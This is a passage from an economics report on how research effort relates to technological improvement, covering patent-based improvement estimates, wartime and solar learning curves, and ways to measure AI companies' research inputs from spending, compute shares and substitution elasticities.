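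Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms to study how R&D relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per unit of R&D have been rising, and the percentage increase in patents that goes with 1% more R&D has stayed flat or risen. Firms whose patents grow faster still raise their labour productivity faster, and the strength of this link has been fairly steady. However, the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. If this is right, productivity growth slowed for reasons other than research productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

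Patent counts can overstate researchers' productivity because companies can file more patents on the same research. In an earlier version of their paper, Fort and colleagues also found little sign of a decline in high-quality patents, which makes extra filing a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Their results cast doubt on the company figures and perhaps on those for the whole economy. They have less bearing on chips, where progress is measured physically, by transistor count, which does not depend on sales. Physical measures are also more useful for forecasting unit cost at fixed quality.

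### Predicting improvement from patents

Christopher Magee, who studied component interactions with Basnet, has spent years comparing improvement rates across technologies. His group's results seem to suggest that research effort matters little. Singh, Triulzi and Magee's *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) estimated yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which together cover 97% of US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015.

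They defined a technology by the overlap of two patent classifications, one American and one international. For example, 20,437 patents belong to the engine class in both systems and form one technology. They then measured how central each patent is in the citation network. If patent C cites B and B cites A, then B lies on the path between the other two, and a patent that lies on many such paths is central. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others, so they compared each patent's centrality three years after it was granted with its centrality in randomly rewired versions of the network. This gave each patent a score between 0 and 1.

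For 30 technologies they also had long records of actual performance. A regression on these gave the formula

K = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where K is the yearly rate of improvement and X is the average centrality of the technology's patents. Before a statistical correction that raises the estimates somewhat, a technology with an X of 0.3 improves by 4.5% a year, one with 0.5 by 15% and one with 0.7 by 54%. Singh and colleagues think central technologies may improve faster because they can borrow more from advances elsewhere. It could also be that other inventors build on a technology because it is improving quickly.

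The average predicted improvement rate is 19% a year, but more than 60% of technologies improve by less than 12.5%. The predicted rate is 43% for semiconductor devices, 13% for a group of batteries and fuel cells, 9% for electric motors and 2% for mechanical hair removal.

In an earlier study of the 30 technologies, Triulzi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a close variant of this centrality measure and the logarithm of the observed improvement rate. Centrality therefore accounts for about 64% of the variation, which is a lot for a measure that uses no data on cost or performance. The errors are still large. If the logarithms of the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.9, about the same as for the predictions, a technology with a predicted rate of 20% has roughly a two-in-three chance of improving by between 12% and 34% a year.

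The predictions are least reliable for software. The 30 technologies account for less than 15% of patents, and few people have kept long records of software performance. Yet the twenty fastest technologies in the results all involve software. Singh and colleagues predict that the fastest, client–server network management, improves by 229% a year, while none of the 27 fields with measured rates in Basnet and Magee's study improved by more than 65%. The patents and the performance records also cover much the same years, so the predictions are not forecasts in the usual sense.

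### Levels of effort and growth of effort

Singh and colleagues used the number of patents in a technology as a proxy for research effort and compared it with the technology's predicted rate of improvement. An extra 10,000 patents was associated with a rate 4.5 percentage points higher, but the number of patents explained only about 2% of the differences in predicted rates between technologies. They cite this as evidence that larger research investments do not make a technology improve faster.

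This test was very unlikely to find a strong effect because the predicted rates come from centrality, and the comparison with rewired networks removes most of the influence of a field's size on centrality. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this for individual patents but argue that an effect could still have appeared after they regrouped the patents into technologies. A test using observed rates would be more convincing.

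Even if the result is right, it does not contradict Bloom and colleagues. In Jones's equation, a technology on a steady path improves at r times the growth rate of its research effort, whatever the level of that effort. If research on two technologies grows by 5% a year and both have an r of 2, both improve by 10% a year, even if one employs 1,000 researchers and the other 10,000. The result does count against Romer's older model, in which ten times as many researchers would produce ten times the growth.

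Bloom and colleagues' figures support Magee's view that the rate of improvement depends mostly on the technology. Research effort in the American economy grew by about 4% a year after the 1930s, compared with 7% for chips. Productivity in the economy grew by about 1.5% a year and transistor counts by 35%. Chips therefore improved more than twenty times as fast with effort that grew less than twice as fast, and most of the difference in improvement rates comes from the difference in r. A high r helps a forecaster identify technologies that improve fast, but it does not mean that they would keep their pace with a fixed research budget.

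Magee and colleagues presented a more serious challenge in a 2016 study, which Singh and colleagues summarise. Performance kept improving exponentially even in technologies where the yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially, and Magee's group concluded that such trends do not depend on effort. If effort had stopped growing for several decades, Jones's equation would be wrong or β would be close to zero. But companies can spend more each year without filing more patents. Even if effort did stop growing, improvement would slow only gradually. If λ is 1 and effort had been growing by 7% a year, the rate of improvement would take about fifteen years to halve, and many performance records are not much longer than that. A better test would check, within each technology, whether improvement slowed after growth in research effort slowed. Singh and colleagues estimate only one rate per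 technology, so their results cannot be used for this test.

### Forecasting tests without research

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts in which they refitted every equation from many different starting years. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's law. None of the equations included research spending.

Farmer and Lafond (2015) used only time, but they worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant trend plus a random shock that never reverses. In the simplest case, the typical error of a forecast is approximately

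K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K here is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With shocks of 10% and twenty past changes, the error is about 25% after five years and 39% after ten. If the forecast for ten years ahead is $100, the actual cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling between $68 and $147. Hindcasts on 53 technologies fitted this pattern well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next.

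Research was left out mainly because yearly data on company research were lacking. Predicting costs from research also requires a forecast of future research, just as Wright's law requires a forecast of production, whereas a trend over time requires only a date.

In most past years, research data would probably not have improved forecasts much anyway. Chip research grew so steadily that an equation with an r of 5 and effort growth of 7% a year gives the same forecast as Moore's law, growth of 35% a year. The two forecasts differ only when effort leaves its trend. If companies had frozen their chip research, with λ at 1, transistor counts after two years would have been 4% below the old trend, too little to notice. After ten years they would have risen 14-fold instead of 32-fold. The trend forecast would then have been off by a factor of 2.3, compared with a typical ten-year error of about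 1.5 in the example above.

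## Natural experiments, company records and engineering breakdowns

Production, research and time usually increase together while costs fall, so it is usually hard to tell from historical trends which of them lowered costs. Unusual events and more detailed records can help separate their effects. During the Second World War, American arms production rose and fell with the needs of the armed forces. A large chemical company kept records of its research on individual products. Engineers can also break a product's cost into physical variables and calculate how much each one saved. This evidence suggests that research produced a good part of the savings attributed to production in learning curves, but it is much less useful for estimating how much research those savings required.

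### American war production

The US Army grew from about 190,000 men in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Lafond and colleagues argue that low prices had little to do with this surge. In 1940 the government still considered price when placing contracts, but by March 1942 its only criteria were speed of delivery and the best use of factory capacity. A War Department review board later wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost may still have influenced the choice between two similar aircraft, but it can't explain the sudden rise in demand for aircraft.

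War production also grew unevenly. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, even while output was shrinking. Lafond and colleagues used such ups and downs to estimate

monthly change in log cost = α + β × monthly change in log experience

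Experience here means cumulative production. The coefficient β is the elasticity of cost with respect to experience, and α is a time trend, the monthly change in cost when experience does not grow. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 trucks. Making 100 more in a month increases its experience by 10%, while making 10 more increases it by 1%. If cost falls much faster in the month with more production, experience is probably lowering it, whereas if cost falls equally fast in both months, the estimated time trend accounts for the fall.

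Lafond and colleagues had monthly data on labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, and on contract prices for branches of the War Department. For another 523 military products, they had one early and one late unit cost from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The learning rates in the table follow from the elasticities they report.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Time trend per month | Share of the fall due to the trend |
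|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 16% | 14% | −2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 7% | 4% | −0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 12% | 7% | −0.4% | 54% |

In the labour-hours data, experience grew by about 20% a month. With an elasticity of −0.217, this implies that labour hours fell by 4.4% a month. The time trend adds 2.2%, for a total fall of 6.6% a month. In the published version of the study (2022), Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions.

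This is good evidence that producing more of something can make it cheaper, but it also means that an ordinary learning curve overstates the effect. In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, Clancy concludes that increasing production would at best have led to about two-thirds of the progress implied by the simple relationship between cost and output, and closer to two-fifths in some of the data. For the 523 products, doubling cumulative production reduced cost by about as much as the time trend did in nine or ten months.

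The three datasets differ in reliability, and the unit costs of the 523 products are the most useful for cost forecasting, even though each product has only two observations. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, partly because most of the labour series are for aircraft, which improved quickly. Factories may also have installed more machines, which save labour but cost money. The contract prices come from only seven branches, and their experience effect loses statistical significance when the equation includes a time trend and disappears when each branch has its own trend. Lafond and colleagues also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods, because its prices rose during the war.

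Estimates of experience also depend on prewar production. American companies built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so for unit costs Lafond and colleagues assumed that each aircraft model started with experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Other assumptions often increased the time trend's share, but no plausible one raised it above about 70%.

Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for individual products, so savings from research may appear in both their time trend and their experience effect, which also includes practice on the factory floor. If a company did more research on the planes it was building in the largest numbers, the resulting savings would count as experience. If government laboratories steadily improved methods that every factory used, those savings would count as part of the time trend. Lafond and colleagues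 doubt that this distorted their results much, because military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. This is plausible, but the effect of research on cost remains unknown.

The war also gave companies less reason than usual to do cost-cutting research. After a contract ended, the government renegotiated the price based on actual costs and typically allowed a profit of 5% to 13%, so a company that found a cheaper method kept little of the saving. Many designs were also fixed. Boeing, for example, froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of an eventual 6,981. Fixed designs make costs easier to compare, but they leave companies much less scope for research.

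### A chemical company's research records

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 specialty chemicals made by a Fortune 500 company. They had the company's detailed records of costs and R&D, a kind of data that Lafond and colleagues lacked. They fitted an ordinary learning curve to each chemical, then used the records and interviews with staff to find out why some had become cheaper faster than others.

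Costs fell most closely in line with production for the chemicals that the company had specifically tried to improve, especially through research on the production process. Production experience generally neither prompted nor informed this research. The company chose its research projects partly by expected sales, which tended to be higher for products with high past output.

Suppose a company could make each of two chemicals $1 per kilogram cheaper with a $200,000 research project. Over the next five years, it expects to sell 100,000 kilograms a year of the first and 10,000 kilograms a year of the second. The research would save $500,000 on the first chemical but only $50,000 on the second, so the company does it only for the first. Someone who fitted a learning curve to the two products would attribute the saving to production experience, even though it came entirely from research.

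In this case, a government could still lower costs by increasing demand, but only because companies expect future sales. A guarantee to buy a product for ten years might lead a company to start research before it has made any units. One large order, with no prospect of another, would add to the company's experience but give it little reason to do research. Wright's law predicts no saving from the guarantee until production starts, and a full saving from the single order.

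The records come from a single company, in an industry where laboratory work can change a production process substantially. In other industries, production experience can be more useful. Clancy describes a 2013 study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car factory during its first year after a major redesign. Defects per car fell steadily with each doubling of cumulative output, although the plant's technology did not change much. For example, workers and auditors noticed that two parts sometimes did not fit together, traced the problem to variation in a moulded part, and solved it by slightly changing the composition of the plastic. When a second shift started work after a week's training, its defect rate on its first full day matched the first shift's. Much of what the workers had learned must therefore have gone into the plant's procedures.

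An older example is the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per working hour rose by almost 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. The economist Erik Lundberg attributed the rise to experience. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) recount the case in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of "learning by doing"*, but they found a more mixed pattern among Indian manufacturers. The law required these companies to report production and sales for each product, and the study used their records from 1988 to 2012. It used prices in place of unit costs because companies with several products did not report the cost of each. Dosi and colleagues checked this substitution on companies with a single product, where prices followed unit costs very closely.

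As cumulative output grew, prices fell for some products and rose for others. Dosi and colleagues conclude that improvement depends on deliberate effort by companies and does not come from repetition alone. This fits the chemical company's experience. Their evidence is less direct, however, because they had data on research spending for whole companies rather than for individual products.

### Improvement before the first sale

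Some technologies improve before commercial production begins, so learning by producing can't explain the improvement. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly during such a period. They attribute the improvements to deliberate R&D, which worked mainly by creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements.

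These cases show that commercial production is not necessary for rapid progress. A learning curve cannot describe them, because cumulative production is zero and never doubles. But the researchers may have benefited from production in other industries, which supplied them with instruments and purified materials. They and their sponsors may also have hoped for large future sales, as the chemical company did.

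Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved. For every material that worked, several others may have failed after years of research, so their 13 successes are a poor guide to what an average research programme achieves. Record performance in the laboratory also does not guarantee a low unit cost in a factory. A small solar cell can convert sunlight very efficiently and still be too expensive to mass-produce.

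### Breaking down the cost of a solar module

Once a product is on the market, an engineer can trace its falling cost to physical changes. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) does this for solar modules, whose cost fell by a factor of 20 between 1975 and 2001. Nemet collected yearly figures on seven factors and built a model to calculate how much each one changed the cost. The factors were module efficiency, plant size, the price of silicon, the amount of silicon used, manufacturing yield, wafer size and the share of modules made from cheaper polycrystalline silicon.

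A solar module's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by the watts it produces per square metre. In an invented example, a square metre of module costs $400 and has an efficiency of 10%, so it produces 100 watts in standard test sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre and costs $4 a watt. Years later, a square metre costs $160 and has an efficiency of 16%, so the cost is $1 a watt. A basic breakdown divides this $3 saving between the higher efficiency and the lower cost per square metre.

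If we change efficiency first, the cost falls from $4.00 to $2.50, and the lower cost per square metre then reduces it to $1.00. If we change the cost per square metre first, the cost falls from $4.00 to $1.60, and efficiency accounts for only the last $0.60. Using logarithms gives the same split in either order. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 and cost fell by a factor of 4, so efficiency's share is ln 1.6 / ln 4, or 34%.

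| Calculation | Saving from efficiency | Saving from a cheaper square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | $1.50 (50%) | $1.50 (50%) |
| Cost per square metre first | $0.60 (20%) | $2.40 (80%) |
| Logarithms | $1.02 (34%) | $1.98 (66%) |

A real module has several costs that add up, such as silicon, glass and labour, so an analyst has to do this for each and then add the savings. The order matters less if the analyst works year by year, because each change is small.

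In the version of Nemet's study published in *Energy Policy* in 2006, larger plants account for 43% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001, higher efficiency for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%. None of the other four factors accounts for more than 3%. The share for plant size depends on how much larger plants are assumed to reduce unit cost. If plants become 100 times larger, unit cost falls by 60% when its elasticity to plant size is −0.2, and by 37% when the elasticity is −0.1.

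Nemet (2007) also concluded that experience in making modules only weakly explains the changes in the three most important of these factors. This is plausible for silicon, since solar companies could buy material that the electronics industry had learned to purify. Experience may help a company run a plant ten times larger, but building one requires money and enough expected customers.

Nemet's explanations for the earlier fall in prices, between 1975 and 1979, are different and include lower-quality modules, smaller profit margins, more competition and standardisation. In the early 1970s almost the only buyer that could afford solar power was the American space programme, so producers could save money when they began selling to customers with lower requirements. Smaller margins affect Nemet's results because he, like most analysts, had to use prices in place of confidential costs. The prices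 are also uncertain. The two most comprehensive surveys give learning rates of 26% and 17% for the same industry, and he used their average.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik developed the method further in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They first calculated how much each engineering variable had contributed, then assigned each contribution to R&D, learning by doing or economies of scale. Higher efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, more than any other variable. Public and private R&D together contributed more than learning by doing or economies of scale over the whole period, but after 2001 economies of scale were nearly as important as R&D.

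Ziegler, Song and Trancik applied the same approach to lithium-ion batteries in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (2021). Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, about 38% of the fall in cost came from storing more charge in each cell and 18% from cheaper cathode materials. They conclude that R&D, especially in chemistry and materials science, probably accounted for more than half of the fall.

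### Deciding what counts as research

The engineering calculation is fairly objective given good data, but assigning each change to a cause requires judgement. Kavlak and colleagues count a change as R&D if it came from laboratory work or other non-routine work, such as an experimental production line. They count it as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine manufacturing, and as an economy of scale if it came from larger plants or purchases.

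The boundary between learning by doing and research is often unclear. In the car factory, production workers noticed the badly fitting part, but someone then had to find the cause and change the composition of the plastic. This could count as learning by doing, because routine production revealed the fault, or as research, because solving it was not routine. Under the OECD's definitions, most such trouble-shooting is not R&D, so an analyst who calls it research is using a broader definition than the one used in the spending statistics.

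In the two-variable solar example, if higher efficiency came entirely from research and the lower cost per square metre came entirely from larger factories, research accounts for 34% of the saving. If research on thinner wafers instead caused half of the fall in cost per square metre, research's share rises to 67%. The measured costs and efficiencies are identical in both cases. An analyst should therefore report a range of shares under different assumptions about what caused each change, particularly for variables such as manufacturing yield, which both research and practice improve.

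Even if the share attributed to R&D is correct, we cannot infer from it what would have happened without research. Larger solar factories needed machines that could process many more wafers, and without the research to develop them, some of the savings from scale would have been lost too. Conversely, companies would have done less research if they had not expected to sell many modules. Kavlak and colleagues conclude that policies to expand the market lowered costs mainly through private R&D and economies of scale, and less through learning by doing. A large share for R&D is therefore not an argument for replacing solar subsidies with government research grants.

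*Solar Photovoltaics*, a later case study by Nemet, concludes that no single cause predominantly explains the improvement in solar power. R&D, scale, learning by doing and knowledge from other technologies all contributed. This conclusion is safer than any exact split of the improvement among these causes.

### Turning a share into a rate

To estimate what more research would achieve, a forecaster also needs to know the amount of research that produced past savings, which cost breakdowns do not measure. If an analyst attributes 60% of a fall in cost to R&D, that 60% could have come from a small programme with excellent ideas or a very large one with mediocre ideas.

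The analyst would have to combine the share with a record of research effort to get a learning-by-research rate. Suppose a technology's cost fell from $100 to $10, and research accounted for 60% of the fall measured in logarithms. Research alone then reduced cost by a factor of about 4, since 10 to the power 0.6 is 3.98. The table shows how the implied rate depends on the growth of the research stock.

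| Growth of the research stock | Elasticity of cost to research | Learning-by-research rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | −1.0 | 50% |
| 16-fold | −0.5 | 29% |
| 64-fold | −0.33 | 21% |

This calculation would avoid some of the problems of regressions for wind and solar power, because the engineering data would separate research from production. Its accuracy would still be limited by the spending records. For solar modules, business research spending is largely estimated, and researchers would also have to decide how much research on electronics and materials to include.

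*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (2025), which extends earlier work on solar modules to whole installations, identified 81 innovations that had affected costs since 1970. Many came from other industries, including semiconductors, metals and glass, so a record of solar research alone would leave out the R&D effort behind them.

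## AI company records: what counts as research effort in AI

AI companies spend more of their research money on computing power than on people, and they use most of that computing power for experiments. A count of researchers leaves out these experiments, while a spending total includes them but combines salaries, which have been rising, with computation, which has become much cheaper. The companies publish few figures on research staff or spending, so outsiders have to estimate research effort from press reports and stock-market filings, with a good deal of guesswork.

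### The inputs to AI research

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance. In their framework, the inputs that improve efficiency are people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems as research workers.

Experimental compute excludes the final training run of a released model, which uses methods that researchers have already found. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent 10% of its 2024 R&D compute on final runs and 90% on experiments, which he defined as any training that did not directly affect a public product. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast experimental compute has grown.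 Cunningham and colleagues assume that it grew roughly as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These counts include salespeople and lawyers, so they overstate the growth in researchers if companies expanded their sales teams faster than their research teams.

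Almost no data exist on the computation used to run AI systems as research workers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

Counting AI workers instead does not help much. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a private research firm's profile of the company that makes Claude, about 950 Claude agents once spent 21 hours searching biological datasets. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The agents used 210 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at $50 per million, the highest price in the profile, these would cost $10,500. The project would therefore look much larger when measured in hours than in dollars. It was also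 biology research, so it should not count as effort to improve AI.

Data is hard to classify. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a direct input to model capability, and they found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on it. But they also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, an analyst who leaves data spending out of research effort but counts the resulting gains as algorithmic efficiency will overstate research productivity.

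### Spending at three companies

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Percentages are shares of each company's total.

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for R&D | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Computing for customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
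| Staff | $2,900m (30%), including other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | – | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |
| Total | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |

These figures put an upper limit on staff's share of research spending. Even if every employee of MiniMax did research, staff would account for only 25% of its combined spending on staff and R&D computing. The same calculation gives 28% for Z.ai and 41% for Anthropic, but Anthropic's result is too high because its staff figure includes other costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model.

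The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports about the company's "optimistic" projections. Epoch AI assumed that all of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training models was R&D computing. The press also reported a gross margin of 40%, and Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue as the cost of computing for customers.

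OpenAI's figures are even less informative. The capefearadvisors newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid nearly half of that to Microsoft. Microsoft supplies computing power for both research and ChatGPT, so the payments do not show how much research OpenAI did.

The ratio of research spending to revenue also depends on how a company records revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud companies and counts their share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. If a company spends $50 on research and makes a $100 sale from which a cloud company keeps $20, research is 50% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 62.5% under OpenAI's.

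### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the first official figures for an expense called "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts this expense at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. Sacra reports compute and infrastructure expense of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion.

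Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense seems to include both research and serving customers, so it does not measure research alone. Sacra notes that it goes beyond the cost of serving customers, and its size is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for the two combined. Epoch AI's two computing figures for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. Anthropic's expense was $2.0 billion in the third quarter of that year, and the full-year total would also be $6.8 billion if the fourth quarter came to about $2.4 billion.

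An outsider therefore has to guess how much of the expense was for research. According to Epoch AI's figures, research took 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. The share may have risen since. After the filing came out, Palazzolo discussed a much higher margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If an 85% margin means that serving customers cost 15% of revenue, it cost $5.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The remaining $13.8 billion, or 73% of the total, would have gone to research and other uses. But companies define margins differently, and some leave out the cost of serving free users. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the research share in 2026, assuming a 60% share in 2025.

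| Research share of the expense in 2026 | Research computing, first nine months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $7.5bn | 2.9-fold |
| 60% | $11.3bn | 4.3-fold |
| 73% | $13.8bn | 5.3-fold |

Unless the research share fell below 40%, Anthropic's spending on research computing grew by a factor of roughly three or more. This is still a wide range for comparing growth in effort with growth in efficiency, and the spending includes final training runs as well as experiments.

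Other large numbers in the accounts have little to do with research. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Its future commitments are a better indication of where effort is heading. Sacra reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under purchase and lease agreements in the twelve months from October 2026, compared with the $39 billion it would spend on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The company could spend this on infrastructure and hiring, so its revenue alone doesn't show how much research it can afford.

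### Combining the inputs

The spending shares that Cunningham and colleagues use to combine inputs stand in for the elasticity of effort to each input. If R is research effort and L, E and K are people, experimental compute and computation for AI workers, the growth rate of effort is

g_R = ε_L × g_L + ε_E × g_E + ε_K × g_K

where each ε is an elasticity and each g a growth rate. Outsiders cannot observe the elasticities, but they can sometimes observe spending. A company that wants the most research for its money will keep shifting its budget until the last dollar spent on people adds as much research as the last dollar spent on computing. At that point, each input's price is proportional to what one more unit of it adds to R. Multiplying price by quantity then gives spending that is proportional to the input's elasticity. If doubling every input doubles R, the elasticities add up to 1,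 so each one equals the input's share of spending, S:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

The assumption about doubling is harmless, because the exponent λ of the idea production function already accounts for any loss from having too many researchers at once. The assumption that companies divide their budgets well is more doubtful. For instance, a company that cannot get enough chips may spend less on computing than it would like, and computing's share of the budget would then understate the elasticity of computing.

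Here is an invented company whose inputs all grow quickly. The shares are averages over the year, and the growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth in quantity | Growth rate | Contribution to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Experimental compute | 60% | 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Computation for AI workers | 10% | 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.23 |
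| All research effort | 100% | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Effort triples in a year, but an analyst who counted only people would think it had doubled. After three years at these rates, effort would be 27 times its starting level, but the analyst would estimate 8 times. The analyst would also overestimate r, the returns to research effort, by 58%.

AI workers contribute slightly more to the growth of effort than people do, although the company spends only a third as much on them. Their share of the budget needs frequent updating. It was smaller at the start of the year, so using shares from then would underestimate the growth of effort.

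### Why no existing price index fits

Often only total spending is known. It grows because the company buys more and because prices change:

growth of spending = growth of effort + average growth of input prices

where the average again uses spending shares as weights. Subtracting price growth from spending growth therefore gives the same g_R as adding up the inputs, but an analyst needs a deflator that matches what AI companies buy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made one does, because computing prices fall rapidly and wages do not.

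Suppose that over the year the invented company's spending rises 2.5-fold, its pay per person rises 20%, and the price of computation falls 30%. If 30% of spending goes to people and 70% to computation, input prices fall 18% on average. Estimates of research effort based on the same spending differ widely depending on the deflator used.

| Deflator | Price change | Apparent growth in effort |
|---|---|---|
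| None | – | 2.5-fold |
| General price index | +3% | 2.4-fold |
| Pay of researchers | +20% | 2.1-fold |
| Price of computation | −30% | 3.5-fold |
| Both inputs, weighted by spending | −18% | 3.0-fold |

Dividing by pay, as Bloom and colleagues do to count effective researchers, misses almost a third of the growth rate here.

The weighted index is hard to build because the prices of staff and computing are both hard to measure. Leading AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. The recorded cost of staff can therefore rise steeply without any increase in research. Computing prices can also rise from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by 78% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the company attributed a fall in its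 profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity bought at higher prices. The amount of computation it bought must have risen by less than 78%, unless its other computing became much cheaper.

A company's own AI workers have no obvious price. The company could value them at the cost of running the chips or at what customers would have paid for the same tokens, which may be several times as much. The choice changes their share of spending and therefore their weight in the index.

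### Whether people and computing power can replace each other

Spending shares are a good guide to what each input contributes as long as the inputs grow at similar rates. If one grows much faster than the other, its contribution depends on how easily it can replace the other. For example, a thousand extra researchers might design experiments that need fewer chips, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

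Economists measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use σ% more computing per person. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table is based on a hypothetical company that spends 40% of its research budget on people and 60% on computing. The company multiplies its research workforce, perhaps by using AI systems, but adds no experimental compute.

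| σ | Effort with 10 times the workforce | Effort with 100 times the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.7 times | 26 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing per employee with the ratio of its pay to the rental price of chips. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used far more of it per person. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes people and computing strong substitutes.

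Whitfill and Wu then considered whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. A fixed amount of computing allows fewer such experiments as models grow, so they measured computing input by the number of these experiments a company could run. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

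The same history can support both results because computing gets cheaper in one version and more expensive in the other. Suppose the price of computation halves, pay rises by 10%, and a leading model takes eight times as much computation as before. Relative to pay, a unit of computation now costs 55% less, but a full-size experiment costs 3.6 times as much. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on computing, the price per unit suggests that it switched to an input that got cheaper, while the price per experiment suggests that it kept buying a more expensive input because it could not do without it.

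Both estimates depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing companies used for research, so they assumed it was one-third of the computing used for training, in every company and every year. The ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs, a ratio 27 times higher. The press report probably counted many experimental runs as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio would. The problem is most serious for the version with frontier experiments, because a fixed ratio means the number of experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

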